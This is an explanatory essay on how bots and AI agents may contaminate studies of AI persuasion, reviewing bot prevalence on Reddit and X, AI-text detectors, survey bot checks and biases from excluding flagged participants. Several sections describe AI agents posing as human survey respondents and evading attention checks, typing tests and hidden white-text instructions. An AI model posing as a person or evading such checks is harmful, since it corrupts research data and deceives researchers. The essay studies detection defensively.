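Labelled collections of Twitter accounts go out of date as bots change. Wang, Lin and colleagues set aside most of the well-known collections because the older kinds of bot in them do not behave like accounts run by a language model. They kept two. One pairs accounts that posted language-model text with human accounts from collections that date from about 2017 to 2019, so a classifier could do well on it partly by learning how accounts collected in different years differ. The other comes from a simulated social network. Their new detector reached an accuracy of 98.46% on one collection and 97.50% on the other, but neither figure shows how accurate it would be on a live forum this year.

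Different tools also classify the same case differently. Botometer returned two scores for each account, one that used features of English text and one that did not. AI-text detectors can agree on most texts and still disagree about many of those that either one flags. Pew Research Center ran two versions of the Pangram detector on a set of web pages and found that they agreed on 96% of them, mostly pages that neither version flagged. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61. If the two versions flagged similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that both flagged a little under half of the pages that either one flagged. Pew still found that the overall percentages were reasonably close, so a detector may be good enough to estimate a total but a poor basis for excluding a particular account.

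The most serious difficulty is that when bots are rare, most of the accounts a bot classifier flags can belong to people. Tests for AI agents in surveys have the same problem. On a forum with 10,000 accounts, 100 of them automated, a classifier that was right about 98.46% of both bots and humans would catch 98 bots and flag 152 people, so about 61% of the flagged accounts would be human. If 1,500 of the accounts were automated, it would catch 1,477 bots and flag 131 people, and 92% of its flags would be correct. Developers usually test their classifiers on collections with about as many bots as humans, where this problem is smallest.

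The people flagged by mistake may also differ from everyone else. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector, run on 59,947 Reddit posts, flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have come from an AI. But an evaluator who deletes every flagged account may remove some kinds of people more often than others, and those people may respond differently to persuasion.

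### The bots that Reddit users notice

Reddit users customarily reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to accounts they think are automated, and two websites have tallied these replies. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) used the tallies in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* to find bots without training a classifier. They kept the accounts with at least ten votes, which gave them 3,389 bots, and retrieved everything those accounts had posted.

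They then grouped the bots into 18 types using 23 features, including when the bots posted, how many forums they used, how varied their vocabulary was and what they wrote about. Some types specialise in a subject, such as gaming or politics, while others hold conversations, moderate forums or answer commands. The types overlap a good deal. They averaged 0.245 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups separate, so another researcher could reasonably have chosen a different number of types. Most of the types existed by 2016, and none has disappeared.

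The number of active bots on Reddit peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall at the start of 2022. That was more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, the interface through which outside software reads and posts. When the charges took effect in July 2023, new posts by bots dropped almost to zero. They partly recovered, then fell again through 2024 and 2025. These figures exclude AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, which has written more than 600 million comments since 2015. The number of bot comments does not decline if AutoModerator is included.

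Evaluators can and should exclude bots like these by name, because AutoModerator alone could overwhelm a human baseline drawn from a forum's comments. Bots that pass as people are a greater threat to a persuasion study, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount them. A covert bot that users recognise may delete its account before it collects ten votes, and one that runs on a good language model may never get any. Bots that only vote, send private messages or hand out awards leave no posts to study. Sun and colleagues therefore warn against reading the decline as a fall in automation on Reddit.

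The Botometer records show when people suspected an account of being automated. Elmas removed the bulk queries made by software, which left about 1.18 million checks of 835,000 Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Most accounts were checked only once, but on 1,859 occasions at least five people checked the same account on the same day. These spikes averaged 21 a month until September 2021 and 75 a month after that. The largest was on 5 August 2022, when 217 people checked Musk's account while his countersuit over Twitter's bot figures was in the news. In October 2022, Musk blamed a "bot attack" for the result of his online poll about peace terms for Ukraine, and later that month there were spikes in checks of Ukrainian and Russian political accounts.

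The accounts that people checked had a median age of 1,418 days, against 728 for Twitter accounts in general, and about four times as many followers, contrary to the stereotype of new, empty accounts. They were also more likely to post about politics or cryptocurrency. Suspicion was somewhat informative, since by August 2026, 22.3% of the accounts that had drawn a spike in checks were suspended, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. But spikes on accounts that mostly replied to others involved relatively low bot scores, and Elmas suggests that when a crowd checks a combative opponent, the opponent is usually human.

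This evidence does not show how many bots there were, because people chose which accounts to check. An evaluator also cannot treat the number of accusations on a forum as a count of bots, because on a forum devoted to argument, a person who argues hard may attract more suspicion than a bot that posts agreeable comments.

### What Reddit removes and whom it checks

Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users encounter them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The number of these accounts present at any moment also depends on how long they last before removal. It would be about 4,200 if they lasted an hour on average and three million if they lasted 30 days. The 100,000 figure presumably includes spam accounts that people run by hand, and it excludes accounts that Reddit never catches. It could rise because there are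 more bots or because Reddit gets better at finding them.

PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Since the end of that month, accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an "[App]" label on their profiles. Developers can register their bots to receive the label, and Reddit also labels some accounts that it has identified itself. Evaluators can now filter out labelled accounts automatically, but people who run covert bots have no reason to register them.

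Reddit may also ask an account that shows signs of automation to confirm that a person is behind it. Huffman said these requests would be rare and "will not apply to most users", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. At first, people could answer with a passkey or a face scan on their own device, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Most persuadees on a Reddit forum will therefore never have passed a check. The accounts that have passed one are those Reddit found suspicious, so they are not a representative sample of users. The checks do not cover AI-written text, which Reddit leaves to each community to regulate.

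In October 2026, Reddit said it planned to make logging in the norm for people who only want to read. A key reason is to curb unauthorised scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). In the second quarter, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors were not logged in, according to Rijo's *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (2026). But much automated traffic consists of programs that copy pages and never post, so counting automated visits would tell researchers little about the accounts an AI argues with. Requiring a login would also not establish that a human was using the account.

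### AI-written posts on Reddit, X and LinkedIn

The most recent figures for AI-written posts come from Pangram and GPTZero, two companies that sell AI-text detectors. Both offer a browser extension that scans posts as the user scrolls. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analysed about a million posts seen by users of Pangram's extension who had agreed to share their data. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports on scans by users of GPTZero's extension. For LinkedIn, the table gives Pangram's rates by post length, taken from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*.

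| Platform | Share flagged by Pangram, April to June 2026 | Share flagged by GPTZero, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% of posts of 50 to 250 words, 41% of longer posts | 42% |
| Facebook | Not measured | 25% |
| X | 10.0% | 13% |
| Reddit | 4.4% | About 5% |

The two companies' results are close, but they share some biases. Both measured posts that reached people who had installed an AI detector, and those people may follow unusual accounts or scan posts they already find suspicious. Recommendation algorithms also determine what appears in a feed. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Spero, says the aim was to learn how much AI content people see. That differs from the share of all posts that are AI-generated, and even more from the share of accounts that are automated. Both companies also benefit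 when people worry about AI text.

The share of AI text on a platform can be much higher than the share of automated accounts. LinkedIn has the most AI text of the three platforms, at 42%, but people there mostly post under their real names, and LinkedIn gives them a button that helps them write with AI. An evaluator who took 42% as the share of automated accounts would greatly overestimate it.

Spero found that 11.6% of Reddit posts that open a discussion were AI-written, while 98.1% of replies were human. The overall average was only 4.4% because replies made up 72% of the sample. If r/ChangeMyView resembled Reddit as a whole, that average would understate AI writing among the persuadees, who write the opening posts, and overstate it in the human baseline, which comes from replies. The 11.6% is not far below the 16% share of automated posters that, on extreme assumptions, could have explained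 away the Zurich result. But an AI-written post can come from a person who asked a chatbot to phrase an opinion, and that person still holds the opinion and can change it.

Part of the difference between posts and replies may come from the detectors. Spero compared posts and replies of similar length and still found opening posts about five times as likely to be AI-written, but Pangram scanned nothing under 50 words, which excludes many replies. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested another detector and found that it separated human from machine text well for posts but only partly for comments. The paper did not estimate what share of Reddit posts from 2024 and 2025 was machine-written, because that would have required assuming that its sample of AI text represented all the AI text on Reddit. It estimated only how much faster machine-written text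 had accumulated in one group of communities than in another, and the result ranged from 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on which language model was assumed to have written the text.

These limits make it hard to establish a trend. The 2.5% estimate that La Cava and colleagues cite covers 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first 11 of those 31 months. If the posts were spread evenly over the period and almost none of the early ones were AI-written, the rate after ChatGPT's release was about 3.9%. The share of AI-written posts has probably grown since then, given Spero's estimate of 11.6%, but the two studies used different detectors and sampling methods.

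Research on the wider web offers a better method. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied several detectors to more than five million pages and corrected for false positives and false negatives. It allowed the error rates to differ between groups of pages and included the resulting uncertainty in its estimate. It found AI text on nearly 25% of pages by August 2026. AI text was much less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and most common on pages that few others link to, so the average is a poor guide to any given site.

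### From a platform to one forum

The share of automated accounts varies at least as much between forums as between websites, and the platform-wide figure averages over all of them. Bots that promote a cryptocurrency have little reason to visit a sourdough forum, and some communities ban AI text while others tolerate it.

Even a correct figure for one forum would not be the figure for a persuasion study, because persuadees are not a random sample of the forum's accounts. They are accounts that posted on a subject the evaluator chose, then answered the AI, and perhaps stayed for several replies. Let p be the share of the forum's accounts that are automated, and let r be how many times as likely an automated account is to end up as a persuadee as a human one. Then

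share of persuadees who are automated = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

Suppose that 5% of a forum's accounts are automated and the evaluator counts only conversations that reach five replies. All the automated accounts reach five because their software answers every message, but only a third of the humans do. Automated accounts are then three times as likely as humans to be counted (r = 3), and they make up about 14% of the persuadees. On another forum, 5% of accounts are also automated, but most of these only vote or repost links, so automated accounts are a quarter as likely as humans to enter the study. They then make up 1.3% of the persuadees.

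An evaluator rarely knows r, but the study's design gives some idea of its direction. Long conversations and political topics that attract campaigns probably raise it. Requiring accounts to be several months old may lower it, unless operators buy old accounts or let new ones age. The evaluator should also consider r separately for the rival persuaders and the voters, since the accounts that open discussions, reply to them and vote on them may be automated to very different degrees.

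A platform-wide figure can still help an evaluator choose which shares of automated accounts to try when calculating how much automation would overturn a result, but it cannot establish that the true share is within the range tried. A small random sample of the study's own persuadees would be more informative, if the evaluator could find out whether each account was automated. If none of 100 randomly sampled accounts were automated, the share among all the persuadees would very probably be below about 3%, whatever the platform-wide figure.

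## Whether automated participants can be detected

An evaluator who checks a sample of persuadees has to decide whether each account belongs to a person. Most research on how to do this comes from online surveys, where researchers control the web page and can record far more than they could see on a forum.

### The checks that Westwood's agent passed

Westwood ran his agent on OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, with a general prompt of about 500 words that gave no guidance on particular questions. He ran each main test 300 times, each with a new persona that had its own age, income, education and home state. In all, the tests included 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions.

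The 99.8% pass rate that other papers quote covers only standard attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading, for instance by telling them which option to choose. Westwood used 20 of these checks, and the agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, as people who click at random sometimes do. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. Most of the other models Westwood tried did the same.

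He also used "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. The agent attempted only 2.3% of them.

The agent still left some signs that it was automated. It named 74.8% of American state capitals correctly, which both Westwood and Gordon consider too high for typical respondents. But the score was 95.5% for personas with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% for those who had not finished high school. A high score from one well-educated respondent would give a researcher no reason for suspicion, so this sign shows up mainly in the average of many agents. The agent's answers to a questionnaire about enjoying thinking were also almost perfectly consistent, and it never agreed with two items on a scale that measures a wish for disorder.

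Westwood says a small change to the prompt fixed the second of these oddities. Gordon objects that someone cheating on a real survey could not keep adjusting the prompt. That is true of questions the cheat has never seen, but many psychological scales are public and anyone can practise on them. A stronger objection is that Westwood never tested the agent inside a live panel.

### Small models and pictures they could not see

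Small open models can pass such checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) wrote a survey and tested agents built on three such models, each of which could run on a single computer. One page had nine ordinary questions and an attention check. Another asked respondents to choose between pairs of pictures, copy out a CAPTCHA and pass an image-based attention check. Most of the 600 runs reached the end of the survey, and all of those passed both attention checks.

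These models could process only text, so they relied on file names and descriptions in the page's code to answer questions about the pictures. When the researchers replaced those with meaningless labels, the agents still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the picture questions fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then gave screenshots to three small models that can process images. Two never finished the survey. The third kept passing the image check and lost much less accuracy on the other pictures without the labels. Hiding the labels therefore stops agents that cannot process images, but it will stop fewer agents as that ability becomes standard. All the models in this study were far weaker than the best now available.

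### Trap questions

Ordinary attention checks failed to separate AI agents from people in a test by CloudResearch, a company that sells bot detection. *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, its white paper from December 2025, compares more than 500 surveys completed by AI agents with more than 500 completed by people. In that comparison, 91.6% of the agents and 88.4% of the people passed all four attention checks. Excluding everyone who failed a check would therefore remove 8.4% of the agents and 11.6% of the people, which would slightly raise the share of agents in the sample.

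Better traps exploit what agents do better than people. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests and kept five: a reverse shibboleth in several parts, two hidden instructions, a typing test, and reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background check for suspicious activity. The hidden instructions ask for an unlikely answer in transparent text, which an agent reads in the page but a person looking at the screen does not see. All five false alarms among the people tested in person involved the reverse shibboleth or at least one hidden instruction.

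Traps miss people who answer most of a survey themselves and ask a chatbot about one question. A hidden instruction can catch some of them, if they copy the whole page into the chatbot and paste back a reply that follows the instruction. Traps also go out of date. Rilla and colleagues note that current models can already solve the psychological tests that Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed in 2024 for catching bots.

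Traps also create a problem in persuasion studies, because having the AI persuader insert an odd question changes the conversation. A human who notices the question may become suspicious of everything else the AI writes.

### Typing, pasting and mouse movements

Behavioural traces record how a participant entered an answer. According to CloudResearch, a person's cursor tends to overshoot its target and swing back, whereas an agent's moves in a straight line or a smooth curve. Agents also often insert text into a page without typing it. The company combined many such traces into one score and reports that it caught 100% of the agents and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the people.

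This is a vendor's result for its own product. The company calls the test a randomized trial in its white paper but describes no random assignment. It says it scored the responses without knowing which came from agents. However, it also fitted a statistical model to the survey completions and does not mention setting some aside to test it. A model with many indicators usually separates the data it was fitted to better than it separates new data.

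Work by Zhang and colleagues independently supports the general approach. Their typing test looked for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. This test alone caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer had been able to practise on the tests.

Typing evidence is less reliable when a person helps the AI. With better instructions and a person assisting, OpenAI's browser agent Atlas failed the typing test in only 63.3% of runs, though the researchers suspect that a flaw in the survey's design lowered the figure. A count of keystrokes will not expose someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it into a laptop. Analyzing pauses and revisions sometimes can, because people make more of both when composing a sentence than when copying one.

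An evaluator working on somebody else's forum has access to none of these traces. Reddit may have data on how a comment was typed, but other users see only the finished comment.

### Text classifiers

According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice for screening out bots was, until recently, to ask participants to justify an answer in their own words, because bots could answer multiple-choice questions but couldn't write justifications. Language models can write them, so researchers now run classifiers on the justifications to detect AI-generated text.

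The best reported figures come from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. *Detecting AI Responses in Survey Data* (Sepulvado, 2025) describes a classifier that NORC trained on answers to the same questions from its panel members and several language models. The classifier's reported precision (the share of flagged answers that an AI wrote) and recall (another name for sensitivity) were both above 99%. General-purpose detectors were right only about 50% to 75% of the time.

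Precision falls when AI text is rare. If NORC's test answers were half human and half AI, and both figures were exactly 99%, precision would drop to 50% in a survey where AI wrote only 1% of the answers.

Human judgement is not a firm standard for checking a classifier. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues examined two surveys run through Prolific and picked out 49 answers that they believed an AI had written. Some told similar stories. For example, a South African and an American each described meeting a small programming problem, solving it with ChatGPT and reflecting on the lesson, in almost the same order and tone. A commercial detector rated 38 of the 49 as entirely AI-written, seven as entirely human and four as something in between. The researchers decided that some of the seven were AI-written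 anyway, because they resembled the others. They may be right, but nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote any of the 49. Other evidence suggests that readers do badly on single texts. The review *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which readers recognised AI-generated texts only 40.45% of the time.

A text classifier cannot distinguish an automated agent from a person who pasted in one AI-written paragraph. It also cannot be used on responses given by moving a slider, which is a serious gap because persuasion research usually measures changes of mind on a scale. On a forum, however, most of the evidence an evaluator has is text.

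### Account history

Managed panels can also compare an account's behaviour across many surveys. Westwood suggests asking panel companies how many surveys each member has completed in the past day, week and month, whether the member has failed earlier checks, and whether the location matches the one on file.

Repeating a weak check can make it useful. Suppose a check flags an agent in 10% of surveys and a person in 1%. Over 20 surveys, it flags 88% of agents at least once, but also 18% of people. If the platform acts only after a second flag, it catches 61% of agents and 1.7% of people. These figures assume that each survey's result is independent of the others, but an agent that the check cannot detect will pass all 20, and a person who types unusually will probably be flagged every time.

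Outsiders don't know how well platforms detect automated participants in practice. Gordon writes that checks on devices, browsers and networks are "close to 100% effective", but the test he describes covered single surveys and did not follow accounts over time. Neither he nor Rothschild and colleagues give an error rate for checks of account history.

An established member who begins to consult a chatbot, or has an agent complete an occasional survey, still has a real identity and a normal past. New accounts have no past to examine. A survey open to anyone may have no accounts, although the pattern of arrivals can still reveal fraud, as it did in the podiatry survey. On a forum, an evaluator can see an account's age and public posts, the kind of evidence that social bot classifiers use, but cannot see its devices.

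### Four checks on one sample

Rilla and colleagues found that different checks may flag few of the same participants, although researchers often combine checks in the hope that they will confirm one another. After the pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, they ran a main study on Prolific with about 1,000 participants. They blocked copying and pasting, recorded attempts, and added three other checks.

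| Check | Share of participants flagged |
|---|---|
| Failing to get past a box that asks people to confirm they are not bots (reCAPTCHA v2) | 0.2% |
| Including the word "hazelnut", as an instruction in white text asked | 1.6% |
| Scoring below 0.7 on a background check of behaviour (reCAPTCHA v3) | 2.7% |
| Trying to copy or paste | 4.7% |

Sixteen participants included the word "hazelnut", and only two of them were among the about 27 with a low background score. The share of participants with at least one flag could have been between about 5% and 9%, depending on how much the other checks overlapped. An evaluator who used only the first check would have reported almost no contamination.

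The small overlap could mean that each check catches only a few of the automated participants. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by tagging some, releasing them and counting the tags in a second catch. If they tagged 27 fish and later found two tags among 16, they would estimate 27 × 16 / 2 = 216 fish. The same calculation would imply that more than a fifth of the participants were automated, but it works only if every flag is correct and the checks catch automated participants independently of each other. The overlap could also be small because many flags were false alarms, or because the checks picked up different things, such as an unusual browser in one case and a person pasting from a chatbot in the other. With only two people in the overlap, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

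Rilla and colleagues also found identical, nonsensical answers from a few participants whom the checks had missed. These participants had perfect background scores, had not followed the hidden instruction and had not tried to copy or paste.

### Agents that nobody has tested

Developers usually measure a detector's sensitivity on agents they have chosen. The results of Zhang and colleagues show how much the measured sensitivity depends on that choice. The table gives the share of completed surveys that failed their typing test and the share that failed at least one of their five tests.

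| Who completed the survey | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Comet with better instructions and human help | 100% | 100% |
| Manus with better instructions and human help | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Atlas with better instructions and human help | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Six agents whose designers had not seen the tests | 100% | 100% |
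| One agent whose designer could practise on the tests | 0% | 0% of the four tests it attempted to evade |

The same tests caught every agent in some rows and none in the last row. The six agents built by outside designers are the strongest evidence for the tests, because the researchers had not chosen the tests to suit those agents. But six designers working on a challenge may not try what thousands of people trying to earn money would.

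The agents on a real platform are also not a random sample of all possible agents, because operators whose agents are caught lose their accounts, while those whose agents evade detection can continue and may tell others how. Suppose 1,000 agents join a platform and its detector removes 950 of them. A new laboratory test on the original mix of agents would still show a sensitivity of 95%, but the 50 agents left on the platform are the ones the detector misses. An evaluator who used 95% sensitivity to correct the flagged share would estimate that there were almost no agents, since the detector would flag almost none of the 50.

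Researchers running real surveys get little feedback when they mistake an automated agent for a human, because an agent that passes their checks goes into the data as a human. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with respondents who lie. For most questions, researchers cannot know whether an answer is true. Pew therefore examined indirect methods, including trap questions about unlikely behaviour, a fraud-detection company's automated screening, and matching respondents to a voter file.

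The extra flags that Zhang and colleagues obtained on real platforms are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the laboratory, the typing test accounted for nearly all detections, and the other four tests raised the detection rate for assisted Atlas by only 3.4 percentage points. On Prolific, those four tests accounted for three quarters of the flagged respondents. The additional respondents might have been using agents unlike those in the laboratory, or they might have been looking up answers themselves.

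Evaluators can test detectors more rigorously than they usually do. CloudResearch says it rewards an internal team for building agents that beat its defences. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly, because advance knowledge of them had the largest effect on evasion. An evaluator who reports a sensitivity should name the agents tested and the date of the test, and treat the figure as an upper limit for agents built to avoid that detector.

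### The people that detectors remove

In one study in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, researchers asked 509 participants to type the word "fiSH" with exactly those capitals, to screen out AI-generated or inattentive answers. They excluded the 69 (13.6%) who got it wrong or left it blank. Copying a highlighted word is easy for a language model, so most of the 69 were probably people. Some may have been careless, while others may have had trouble reading the screen or used a phone that changed the capitals.

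People who use assistive software are at particular risk of being mistaken for agents, because the software handles a page in a similar way. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind person, works from the page's code. It may read out an instruction meant to be hidden, depending on how the researcher hid it, and the listener cannot tell that sighted participants don't see it. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence with few or no keystrokes. The picture labels that Panda and colleagues removed to confuse agents include the descriptions that blind people rely on, so a survey without them excludes blind participants too. Developers can make allowances for such tools, as Zhang and colleagues did when they adjusted their typing test for autocomplete.

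Evidence suggests, but does not establish, that bot checks wrongly exclude some people writing in a second language. Westwood warns that harder tests may exclude them and people with less education, but has no data on this. Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that his team had traced apparent bots to people who spoke little or no English. This shows that weak English can be mistaken for automation, but not how often honest participants are excluded for it. On Reddit, a detector flagged posts by users who were probably autistic slightly more often than posts by others.

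The validations by CloudResearch, Sepulvado, and Zhang and colleagues report error rates for people in general, but these rates can differ greatly between groups. If 10% of participants are non-native speakers, a check that wrongly flags 12% of them and 1.3% of everyone else has an overall false-positive rate of 2.4%. A sample of 211 people would include about 21 non-native speakers. Even if the check flagged none of the 21, its true false-positive rate for non-native speakers could be as high as 13%.

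How much this distorts a persuasion result depends on how strict the check is. Suppose non-native speakers move 12 points after talking to an AI and everyone else moves five, for a true average of 5.7. The check just described would lower the measured average by less than 0.1. A check that removed 13.6% of the whole sample, including half of the non-native speakers, would lower it by about 0.3, enough to matter in a close comparison between two models. Evaluators can look for this distortion by reporting results with and without the flagged participants, and by comparing the languages, ages and devices of those flagged with those of everyone else.

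Exclusion may affect a person beyond the study. CloudResearch permanently bans participants it catches using AI. Rilla and colleagues warn that repeatedly misclassified people may lose trust in research and put less effort into it. A participant who dictates every answer could trigger the same check in survey after survey, and the platform might take the repetition as confirmation of AI use.

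## Designs that verify human counterparts

Detectors miss some automated participants and wrongly remove some people, so evaluators have good reason to establish who the counterparts are before a study starts. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for rival persuaders, whom they can hire and get to know. They usually know much less about persuadees, whom they recruit by the thousands through crowdwork platforms.

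### AI against hired persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 295 human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees in total. In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for up to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

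The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific workers, 87 workers hired from among the best in a tournament of 1,154, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

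| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

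Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the persuadees who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The researchers took several steps to keep AI-generated text out of human participants' messages. Their software paired each persuadee with a persuader who was currently logged in, and ended the conversation if either was inactive for four minutes. It also disabled copy and paste, which earlier trials suggest reduces AI use but doesn't eliminate it. Human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose each message during the conversation. Persuadees had to pass an engagement screen in which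 GPT-4 assessed a written answer. The researchers had recruited the debaters and canvassers for their track records, so they knew whom they had hired.

None of this establishes who composed a message. A debater competing for £1,000 could have entered the persuadee's argument into a chatbot on a phone and typed its answer into the laptop. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to send an average of 54 words, which is enough time to do that. Outsiders can't check most of the transcripts for signs of this. The researchers withheld all but 24 because many contain personal data and people could use them to train more persuasive AI.

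### How much hidden AI use would matter

Secret AI use by the human persuaders would strengthen the study's main conclusion. Suppose that AI wrote the lay persuader's side in 10% of the conversations, and that those conversations moved persuadees by 12.9 points, as the study's own AI did. The effect of laypeople writing for themselves would then be

(4.7 − 0.10 × 12.9) / 0.90 = 3.8 points

The AI's lead over them would be 9.1 points instead of 8.2.

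Retyped AI text would probably have been less persuasive than that. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 50 words per message and imposed a delay of about 90 seconds, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People who copy from a second screen face similar limits. If their conversations moved persuadees by 9.7 points, as the coached debaters' did, the true effect of lay persuaders would be 4.1 points.

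This also limits what can be learned from individual scores. The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none beat the unrestricted AI. But a person who retyped a chatbot's answers in every conversation might have scored about 9.7, close to the best individual estimate of 9.9. A high score could therefore come from either skill at persuasion or use of a chatbot.

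Automated persuadees are a greater threat, because they could create a lead that doesn't exist among humans. If AI and laypeople were equally persuasive to humans, at least 8.2% of the persuadees would have to be automated to explain the AI's lead, even if every automated persuadee ended at 100 after talking to the AI and at 0 after talking to a layperson. A more plausible case is that 5% were automated and favoured the AI by 20 points more than humans did, which would add one point to its lead.

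Automated participants could more easily explain the results at follow-up, when the AI's lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points. If 5% of the persuadees were automated, a 30-point lead among them would account for the whole difference. To produce that lead months later, an automated account would need some record of the original conversation, such as its saved answers.

### Checking what participants wrote

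*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in July 2026, with a check for AI use afterwards. 1,500 British adults recruited through Prolific talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people given no notice about the chatbot and by 13.1 among those shown a label saying it was an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion.

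Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers asked people what they would change about the world, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was coherent. This removed 56 people, and another 53 failed both attention checks. A screen like this catches gibberish, but a chatbot would pass it easily.

The researchers later ran each participant's chat messages and a written explanation of their views through Pangram's AI-text detector. It flagged 92 of the 1,500 participants (6.1%), roughly in line with earlier studies that asked people to write. The rate rose from 0.7% for people who wrote fewer than 50 words to 18.7% for those who wrote more than 200. AI may make it easier to write at length, or the detector may miss AI use in short texts.

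Removing the 92 flagged participants hardly changed the results. Compared with no notice, revealing the chatbot's aim reduced its effect by 6.8 points in the full sample and by 7.2 points without them. The label alone still made no difference. These numbers imply that revealing the aim had almost no effect on the flagged participants, as would be expected if it didn't influence AI-assisted answers. But there were only about 30 flagged people per group, far too few to establish this.

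The check is reassuring about AI-written text, but it could not detect a participant who wrote their own messages and let an AI choose the ratings.

### Why exclusion after treatment can bias a result

Removing flagged people can unbalance randomised groups if the treatment affects who gets flagged. In the disclosure study, participants who learned the chatbot's aim wrote slightly more messages than those who received no notice (3.4 against 3.0 on average), and Pangram flagged longer texts more often. The disclosure could therefore have changed who was flagged. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr sensibly kept everyone in their main analysis and excluded flagged participants only as a check.

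The bias can arise even when no participant uses AI. Suppose that 20% of people are stubborn and don't move when an AI argues with them, while everyone else moves ten points, so the true average effect is eight points. The stubborn people write long, careful rebuttals, and a detector wrongly flags half of these people as using AI. In the control group nobody has anything to rebut, so the detector flags nobody. After the evaluator removes the flagged people, the measured effect is 8.9 points, because the treatment group has lost half of its stubborn people.

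Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found a much larger distortion in real data. They told some participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. They then split the sample by how close participants said they felt to the judge politically when asked after the treatment. The news appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 points among the rest. The news had changed people's view of the judge's politics, so the treated participants who felt close to her were more conservative than the untreated participants who did.

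Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that nearly half made this mistake by controlling for, or selecting on, something the treatment could have affected.

Many researchers try to rule out the problem by testing whether dropout differs between groups. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings about persuasive chatbots, reports no significant difference in dropout. One comparison was close to significant (p = 0.064), and the result barely changed without that group. However, Montgomery and colleagues point out that a non-significant test doesn't prove the groups don't differ. Two groups can also lose the same number of people but different kinds of people.

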